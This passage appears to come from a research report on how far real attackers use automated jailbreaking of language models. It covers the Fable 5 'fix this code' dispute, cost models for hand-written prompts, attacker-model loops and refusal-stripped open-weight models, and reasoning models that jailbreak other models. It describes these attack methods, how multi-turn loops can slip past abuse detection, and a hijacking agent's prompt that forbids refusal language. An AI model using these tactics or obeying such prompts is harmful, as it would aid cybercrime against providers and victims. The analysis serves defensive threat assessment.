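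This is the best-supported explanation for the cases in threat reports, but it is weaker for requests that are harmful whoever makes them, such as requests for ransomware. A false purpose helps less with those requests, so an attacker who can't disguise or divide the task has a stronger reason to search for a jailbreak.

### The request behind the Fable 5 dispute

The most consequential jailbreak of 2026 seems to have been an ordinary request. Researchers at Amazon found it, and the US government responded by imposing export controls. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals from using them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

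Fortune (2026) summarised the technique as "Fix this code," a description from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review the Amazon researchers' report. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), she explains that the researchers gave the models code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used a manual process with several steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

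The request was therefore ordinary, but the three-word summary leaves out the work that followed and makes the result sound entirely harmless. A script that tests whether a fix works may also demonstrate the original flaw, and in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Moussouris and Anthropic both opposed the restrictions, so neither is a neutral source, although Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her. Their descriptions agree, and Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. It also said the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

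Moussouris argued that this was not a jailbreak, because the model was doing what defenders need it to do. Under the definition used here, whether it was a jailbreak depends on whether Anthropic had set Fable 5 up to refuse this help or only to refuse requests with more suspicious wording. Either way, the published accounts describe people rewording a request by hand and do not describe a program searching for the right words.

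The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Tom's Hardware, a single filter aimed at this one technique ended the 18-day standoff. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a simple way to weigh such a trade-off. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on ordinary inputs, 1% of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, and all errors are equally harmful. The attacks lower its overall accuracy by 0.95 percentage points (95% × 1%), to 94.05%. A hardened version that is at least as accurate on attacks as on other inputs is therefore worth using only if it is right at least 94.05% of the time. If attacks are rarer, hardening must reduce accuracy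 by less to be worthwhile.

The same reasoning applies to a filter that blocks honest programmers. A provider can justify more false alarms if a successful attack would do much more harm than a wrongly refused request, as Raff and colleagues point out about fraud. Otherwise, it must let many ambiguous requests through, and attackers can keep imitating them.

### How easy a jailbreak is to find and use

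After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The scale is an early draft. It combines four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
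- **Discoverability:** how easily a threat actor can obtain the technique.

The last two scores measure some of the costs that the economic argument is based on. A persona prompt that anyone can copy from a forum would score highly on both, as would a working suffix posted online. A suffix that specialists took months to find and reported confidentially would score zero for discoverability.

The scale therefore makes it easier to separate the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of using one. Automated search helps most with finding one. Once someone has published a jailbreak, most users never need the search program.

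The scale doesn't provide an independent verdict on the Fable 5 request, because Anthropic designed it after arguing that other public models could find the same flaws. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

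### Failed attempts and the risk of a ban

Repeated failures can draw attention to an attacker. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that many attack papers leave out the preparation a real attacker would need. One such paper describes hospital staff evading a system that flags suspicious access to patient records. A nurse or doctor would first have to get access to the detector, which would itself be unusual, and then send it a flood of queries without being noticed.

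Eykholt and colleagues also found that this kind of probing looked very different from normal use and that simple detection methods could stop existing attacks before they began. Their study concerns attacks on classifiers, but a chatbot provider could similarly notice an account that sends dozens of versions of the same harmful request.

The risk of a ban is therefore a plausible reason to avoid toolkits and attacker-model loops, but it isn't a reason to avoid running a suffix search on a downloaded model. The risk also doesn't deter everyone. The AI company that tried more than 12,000 techniques on Claude accepted thousands of refusals, and some state hackers already have software that spreads requests over many accounts.

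### Models that need no jailbreak

An attacker can avoid refusals by running an open-weight model that someone has modified not to refuse. The attacker then has no account to lose, and no provider can fix the weakness. Trim recommended this as a last resort in a guide to jailbreaking Claude. A hosted model that rarely refuses has some of the same advantages, and DeepSeek, which VAPOR PANDA chose, may have been such a model.

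Threat reports show that people still jailbreak Gemini and Claude even though unrestricted models are available, presumably because the closed models are more capable or more convenient. Unrestricted models therefore remove the need for a jailbreak in many simple tasks, but less often in tasks that require the best available model.

### Stolen access

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case that the security company Symantec discovered with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators of a hacking agent mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt.

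The agent looks for AI models left open to the internet, then uses them to plan and run attacks. The prompt told the model to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attackers. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and included about 74 tools. The models' owners pay for the computing, and the attackers stay anonymous and avoid account bans.

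The prompt also contained a jailbreak in readable language. It described reading secret files as ordinary development work, cast the model as a companion devoted to the operator, and forbade it to use words associated with refusing. Markovic doesn't say how the operators wrote it or mention any program that tested alternatives. The decoy was not a real model, so the case doesn't show whether the jailbreak worked.

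This case helps test the economic argument because hijacked access removes two of the main drawbacks of automated jailbreaking. The operators would not have paid for failed attempts, and any ban would have applied to the victim. They still sent a ready-made prompt that relied on a false purpose and a role. One explanation is that the prompt already worked well enough on the models they usually found. Many of the exposed models may also have been open-weight ones with weak safeguards.

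### A cost comparison with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how these costs fit together. Let *B* be the cost of building a method, *n* the number of tries before a fix stops it working, *t* the cost of each try and *s* the share of tries that produce a usable answer. All the tries together cost *B* + *nt* and produce *ns* usable answers, so each usable answer costs

(*B*/*n* + *t*) / *s*

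The prices and success rates in the table are invented to show how the formula works. A "try" with an attacker-model loop means one complete run, which may involve many queries. A hand-written prompt costs more per try because a person has to adapt it to the task.

| | Hand-written prompt | Attacker-model loop | Open-weight model with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $100 | $1,800 | $50 |
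| Cost per try | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| **Cost per usable answer:** | | | |
| 20 tries before a fix | $15.00 | $113.00 | $5.40 |
| 100 tries | $5.00 | $23.00 | $1.40 |
| 1,000 tries | $2.75 | $2.75 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 tries | $2.53 | $0.73 | $0.41 |

With these numbers, someone who needs only a few answers is better off writing the prompt by hand, even though the loop succeeds twice as often. The two methods cost the same at 1,000 tries. At 10,000 tries, the loop costs less than a third as much per answer.

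Frequent fixes could also make the loop cheaper than writing prompts by hand. Suppose the provider blocks each hand-written prompt after 100 tries, and the attacker spends another $100 on a replacement. Each usable answer costs $5, however long the attacker continues. If the loop can find new prompts after each fix and lasts for 10,000 tries, each of its usable answers still costs $0.73. A fix aimed at one technique, like the Fable 5 filter, might therefore hinder an attacker who relies on a single hand-written prompt more than one who runs a program.

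Stronger defences can have the same effect if they stop hand-written prompts more often than automated ones. If the success rates fell to 2% for hand-written prompts and 10% for the loop, then after 1,000 tries each usable answer would cost $55 by hand and $22 with the loop.

Account bans favor writing prompts by hand. Suppose each refused query has a 5% chance of losing the attacker a $20 account, which adds an average of $1 per refusal. If the loop gets 20 refusals in each run, its cost per usable answer at 1,000 tries rises from $2.75 to $27.75. A hand-written prompt, with one query per try, would cost $4.25 per usable answer. Most of this difference would disappear if the attacker used stolen accounts.

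The result also depends heavily on the cost of building the loop. If that cost fell from $1,800 to $200, the loop would be cheaper than the hand-written prompt at any number of tries, as long as bans were not a problem. This is a weakness in the economic argument, because free toolkits already include attacker-model loops, and for someone who can install one, the cost may be closer to $200 than $1,800.

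An attacker could also use the open-weight model instead of the loop, and it is the cheapest option in every row of the table. It stops being the cheapest if the task is too difficult for it. If only 1% of its answers were usable, each usable answer would cost $25 after 1,000 tries, about nine times as much as with the loop.

Automation therefore makes the most sense for someone who needs many answers from a particular closed model and can't easily disguise the request. The AI company that searched for ways to extract Claude's reasoning fits this description. It wanted the results for a larger campaign, and no other model could supply Claude's reasoning. A hacker who wants help with one router and can pose as a security auditor has much less to gain from automation.

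## Could automated jailbreaking be happening unseen, or be about to spread?

Some automated jailbreaking probably goes unreported, and attacker-model loops are much easier to miss than suffix search. The published cases are too few and too selective to rule out that a sizeable minority of attackers use loops. Loops are also more likely to spread than suffix search, because a reasoning model can now run one from a single written instruction.

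### The case that investigators are missing it

Most of the evidence for low uptake is an absence of reported cases. But threat reports might look much the same if many attackers were using automated loops, because the prompts these loops produce resemble the persona prompts in those reports.

Some attackers also have the necessary skills, as the Russian espionage group's self-rebuilding malware showed. Anthropic writes that sophisticated and persistent attackers "continuously test our safeguards", but this could mean testing by hand or with software.

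How much weight the absence of cases can bear depends on what each method leaves behind.

#### Suffixes

An attacker can search for a suffix on a private copy of an open-weight model without any provider logging the search, but the finished suffix stands out once the attacker sends it to a hosted model. Software would be less likely to flag a suffix adapted to pass a perplexity filter, but an analyst who read it would probably still find it odd.

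A suffix attack could stay hidden if the attacker used it only on a downloaded model. But someone who controls the model can remove its refusals instead, so they have little reason to use a suffix. If criminals were regularly using suffixes on Gemini or Claude, Google and Anthropic would have had a good chance of noticing.

#### Loops

PAIR and TAP send a provider many versions of the same harmful request, a recognisable pattern that newer loops can avoid. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models, which plan before they answer, hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Each conversation began with a greeting, and the attacker gradually worked towards the forbidden subject. The researchers put the harmful request in the attacker's instructions and never gave it to the target word for word. A provider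 looking for repeated versions of one refused request might therefore find nothing.

The attackers' tactics would not reveal that they were automated either. They used flattery or rapport in 85% of their messages and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%. An analyst could easily group such a conversation with the persona prompts.

Message length and speed are better clues to automation. When the attacking models used technical jargon, their messages averaged 532 tokens, and the longest had 8,001. The example persona prompt that Google Threat Intelligence Group published from its May 2026 investigation has three sentences and about 40 words. That looks more like something a person typed, although Google may have shortened it, and an attacker could tell a model to be brief. A provider could also check whether replies arrived faster than a person could type them.

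### What 30 reports without a case can rule out

Suppose a share *p* of all attackers use automated jailbreaks, and each of *n* independent reports describes one attacker chosen at random. The chance that none of the reports contains an automated jailbreak is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

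The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 30 reports, the approximation gives a bound of 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). So even under ideal conditions, nearly one attacker in ten could be using automation without a case appearing in 30 reports.

In practice, the bound is higher. If investigators recognise and mention only a share *d* of the automated jailbreaks in their cases, it becomes 3/(*nd*), so a *d* of one in five raises it from 10% to 50%.

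Selective publication can raise or lower the bound. For example, if 25 of 100 attackers automate and companies publish those 25 cases at a third of the usual rate, automated cases would make up only 10% of published cases (8.3 out of every 83.3). A 10% bound on published cases would therefore allow a true share of 25%. The table uses the 3/*n* approximation and invented assumptions.

| Assumption about the 30 reports | Upper bound on the true share |
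|---|---|
| Independent, chosen at random, and every automated jailbreak recognised | 10% |
| Only ten are really independent | 30% |
| Investigators recognise half of automated jailbreaks | 20% |
| Investigators recognise one in five | 50% |
| Investigators recognise one in ten | 100%, so no bound at all |
| Companies publish automated cases a third as often as others | 25% |
| Companies publish automated cases three times as often | 4% |
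| One in five recognised, and published a third as often | 75% |

Companies that found a case of automated jailbreaking would probably publish it. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases to publish, and a criminal running an automated jailbreak search would be novel. But a company might keep quiet about an attack that still worked.

The chance of recognition matters more, and it differs by method. If investigators would recognise four out of five suffixes, 30 reports without one would suggest that at most about 12.5% of attackers use them. If investigators would recognise only one loop in ten, 30 reports without one would be consistent with any share of attackers using loops.

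Only 14 of Anthropic's 37 cases are usable here, because in the other 23 Anthropic does not state how the attacker dealt with refusals, if there were any. Those 14 give a bound of about 21%, and they are not independent, because all of them passed through one company's detection systems. The count of zero also depends on leaving out attempts to copy Claude, including those by the AI company that tried more than 12,000 extraction techniques. With one positive case instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the bound for 30 reports rises to 16%.

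All these figures cover only attackers who were caught. They may overrepresent attackers who run crude loops, because repeated refusals attract attention, and may entirely miss those who run subtler ones.

### What the incident catalogues contain

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue labels each case study as either an exercise (research) or an incident (a real attack). The July edition lists 50 exercises and 18 incidents (MITRE, 2026). None of the 18 incident descriptions mentions an optimised suffix or an attacker-model loop.

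The labels do not always show who was responsible. One entry labelled an incident involves security researchers who found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had left its code exposed. Another, labelled an exercise, involves a man who used prompts to take secrets from a public maths application and then told its makers. A reader who wants only criminal cases has to check each entry.

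Few of the incidents could have involved a jailbreak. In one, a man wore wigs to fool an identity check, and in another, a gang sold a deepfake tool. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, seems even less suited to the question. Most of the entries that MITRE cites from it have titles about the victim and the harm, such as a voice-cloning fraud, so they seem unlikely to include the wording of a prompt.

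#### Storm-2139

The closest match in ATLAS is a criminal group called Storm-2139. It used stolen credentials to get into customers' accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, then sold access to people who made prohibited content, including sexual images of celebrities. The group wrote its own program, de3u, which MITRE describes as custom jailbreak tooling.

According to MITRE's summary of Microsoft's findings, the group revised prompts that the filters had blocked, substituted descriptions of celebrities, and used altered wording or technical notation. It is unclear from the summary whether people or software chose the new wording. This was automated jailbreaking by criminals if de3u generated variations and kept those that worked, but not if people rewrote the prompts and used de3u only to send them.

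The case also shows how slowly incidents can reach the catalogue. Microsoft announced legal action in January 2025, and MITRE added the case on 30 June 2026, nearly 18 months later. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and introduced a faster process for analysing major incidents, which should reduce the delay. For now, the lack of a case from 2026 in the catalogue is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

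#### Evidence that appears twice

One ATLAS incident involves phishers who altered company logos by hand to fool a detector. The altered pages got past the part that compares logos, but other parts of the detector caught them. MITRE's source for this case is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, so ATLAS repeats that paper's evidence that attackers work by hand rather than confirming it independently.

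Another incident points slightly the other way, because the attacker automated the production of variants. In 2020, they used a public program to make many altered copies of one ransomware family and uploaded them to a virus-sharing site, which corrupted the data that security companies' models learn from. MITRE does not describe the program using a detector's responses to choose among the copies.

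Some cases may be known only to a closed group. MITRE (2024) set up a scheme for trusted contributors to exchange protected and anonymised data about AI incidents. A suffix attack on a company's chatbot could be in that data without appearing in the public catalogue.

### A claim that criminals have no part in

One article does report GCG being used in real incidents. *GCG-Class Adversarial Suffix Attacks* (2026), an unsigned guide on a website about attacks on machine learning, describes three patterns from "real engagements" in the first quarter of 2026. In one, a suffix got a customer-support bot to send emails outside the customer's own domain. In another, a suffix found on a base model also worked on a version that someone had trained further. In the third, the attacker hid the suffix in material the model retrieved.

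The article names no client, exact date or document for any of the three accounts, and no case description in ATLAS matches them. Even if they are accurate, they may describe authorised tests, because the article is written for professional testers and defenders and uses the word "engagement", which is security consultants' term for work a client has hired them to do. The accounts are worth investigating, but they are not evidence that a threat actor has used a suffix.

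### Reasoning models as attackers

Attackers may no longer need special software, which is the most important change since PAIR. Hagendorff and colleagues gave each attacking model a system prompt with its goal and some suggested tactics, then left it to plan and conduct the conversation. They argue that this makes jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts.

The researchers tested 70 harmful requests with every combination of four attackers and nine targets. Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. The headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) for which at least one of the 36 combinations produced the top score, not the chance that an attempt works.

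The results for individual models are more informative. In the table, a request counts as a success for an attacker if it worked on at least one target, and as a success against a target if it worked for at least one attacker.

| Model | Role | Requests with the top harm score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 13% |
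| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61% |
| o4-mini | Target | 34% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 3% |

The conversations made a large difference, since even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to only 4% of the requests when the researchers sent them directly. But against Claude 4 Sonnet, four attackers together succeeded on only two of 70 requests. The method would help an attacker most against models that are already fairly easy to break.

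Cybercrime had the highest share of top-scoring replies, at 7.9% across all combinations, compared with 2.3% for drugs. This matters because many known attackers want help with hacking. Even the cybercrime rate, which is for single replies, is far below 97%.

Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the model it was attacking, and sometimes became confused and argued for safety. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once it had succeeded. None of the attackers produced much beyond the tactics in their instructions. The models date from 2025, and newer ones should be better at both attacking and resisting, so the table is a poor guide to current success rates. The finding most likely to remain true is that the attacks are easy to set up.

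### Agents that write the attack software

A coding agent could do the remaining technical work. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edits a program for generating jailbreaks. After each edit, a test script runs the program against several target models, and three judge models score the replies. The system keeps or reverses the edit based on the score. The agent also sees which techniques worked on which targets and the judges' reasons.

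This goes further than PAIR, which revises one prompt at a time, because the agent revises the method that writes the prompts and can change its structure as well as its settings. The *Claudini* agents did the same for suffix searches, with no human involved after the start.

Defenders have good reasons to build automated jailbreaking systems. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to withstand one. As these systems become a routine part of testing, working examples will be easier to find, as will coding agents that can reproduce them.

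Automated jailbreaking could be harder to track when someone asks an agent to write the attack loop, because that person never downloads PyRIT or garak and has no recognisable package on their computer. Download counts, already a weak guide to misuse, would become almost useless. The agent may refuse to write attack software or to play the attacker, but criminals who already choose permissive models for hacking could do the same here.

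### Cheaper searches and stronger refusals

*GCG-Class Adversarial Suffix Attacks* also argues that falling costs will bring suffix search to ordinary attackers. According to the paper, a search originally took about four hours on a data-centre processor, which cost $200 to rent, and now takes 30 to 90 minutes on a consumer graphics card, which uses 50 cents of electricity. The $200 figure is hard to reconcile with the four hours, because it would mean $50 an hour for one processor.

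Even if the current figure is right, lower costs may not change much. Researchers were already running GCG in under two hours per request in 2023, which any organised criminal group could have afforded. The larger problem for attackers is that suffixes found on open-weight models rarely work on the strongest closed ones, and a cheaper search does not fix that. A cheaper search would help more with methods that query a closed model directly, where the attacker spends money on each query and loses accounts to bans.

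Stronger refusals are a better reason to expect automation, because they can make an automated loop cheaper than writing prompts by hand, as the cost comparison in the previous section showed. But so far, the attackers that Anthropic describes have mostly split up their tasks or moved to models with weaker safeguards. That could change if those models became much less capable than the protected ones, or equally strict.

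### Hobbyists

Hobbyists may start using automated jailbreaking loops before criminals do. They have time to experiment, and many lose little if a provider closes their account. But few Crucible users automated their attacks, and automation may make jailbreaking less appealing to people who do it for fun.

A crowd can also do much of what an automated jailbreaking program does. In 2016, users of the forum 4chan coordinated to feed abusive language to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. MITRE records that Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The communities that later shared and repaired DAN prompts were also running a kind of search for prompts that worked.

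Reasoning models suit hobbyists better than GCG does. The attack in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment consists mainly of a system prompt, and hobbyists already know how to copy, edit and share prompts. A prompt that tells one chatbot to attack others could spread the same way role-play prompts do. Criminals read the same public forums, so they could plausibly pick up the method from hobbyists.

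### How quickly uptake could change

Offensive agent frameworks show how fast attackers can adopt a method that works. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an approach it had described in one espionage campaign ten months earlier had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It noted that public frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same functionality.

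Loops could spread as quickly as those hacking frameworks, since they need less equipment and the same people could set one up. But the incentive is weaker, because a hacking framework gets an attacker into a victim's network, while a loop produces only a prompt, which has several substitutes. Loops are most useful against a model that is capable enough to be worth the trouble, strict enough to resist hand-written prompts, and still weak enough for a program to break. There may now be few targets that meet all three conditions for an ordinary criminal.

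Even so, a confirmed case of a criminal using an attacker-model loop within the next year or two would not be surprising. A wave of GCG suffixes against leading closed models would be more surprising, because the suffixes would have to transfer better and attackers would have to change their habits. The first signs of wider use might be forum members sharing instructions for attacker models, or a seller promising to replace each jailbreak within minutes of a fix.
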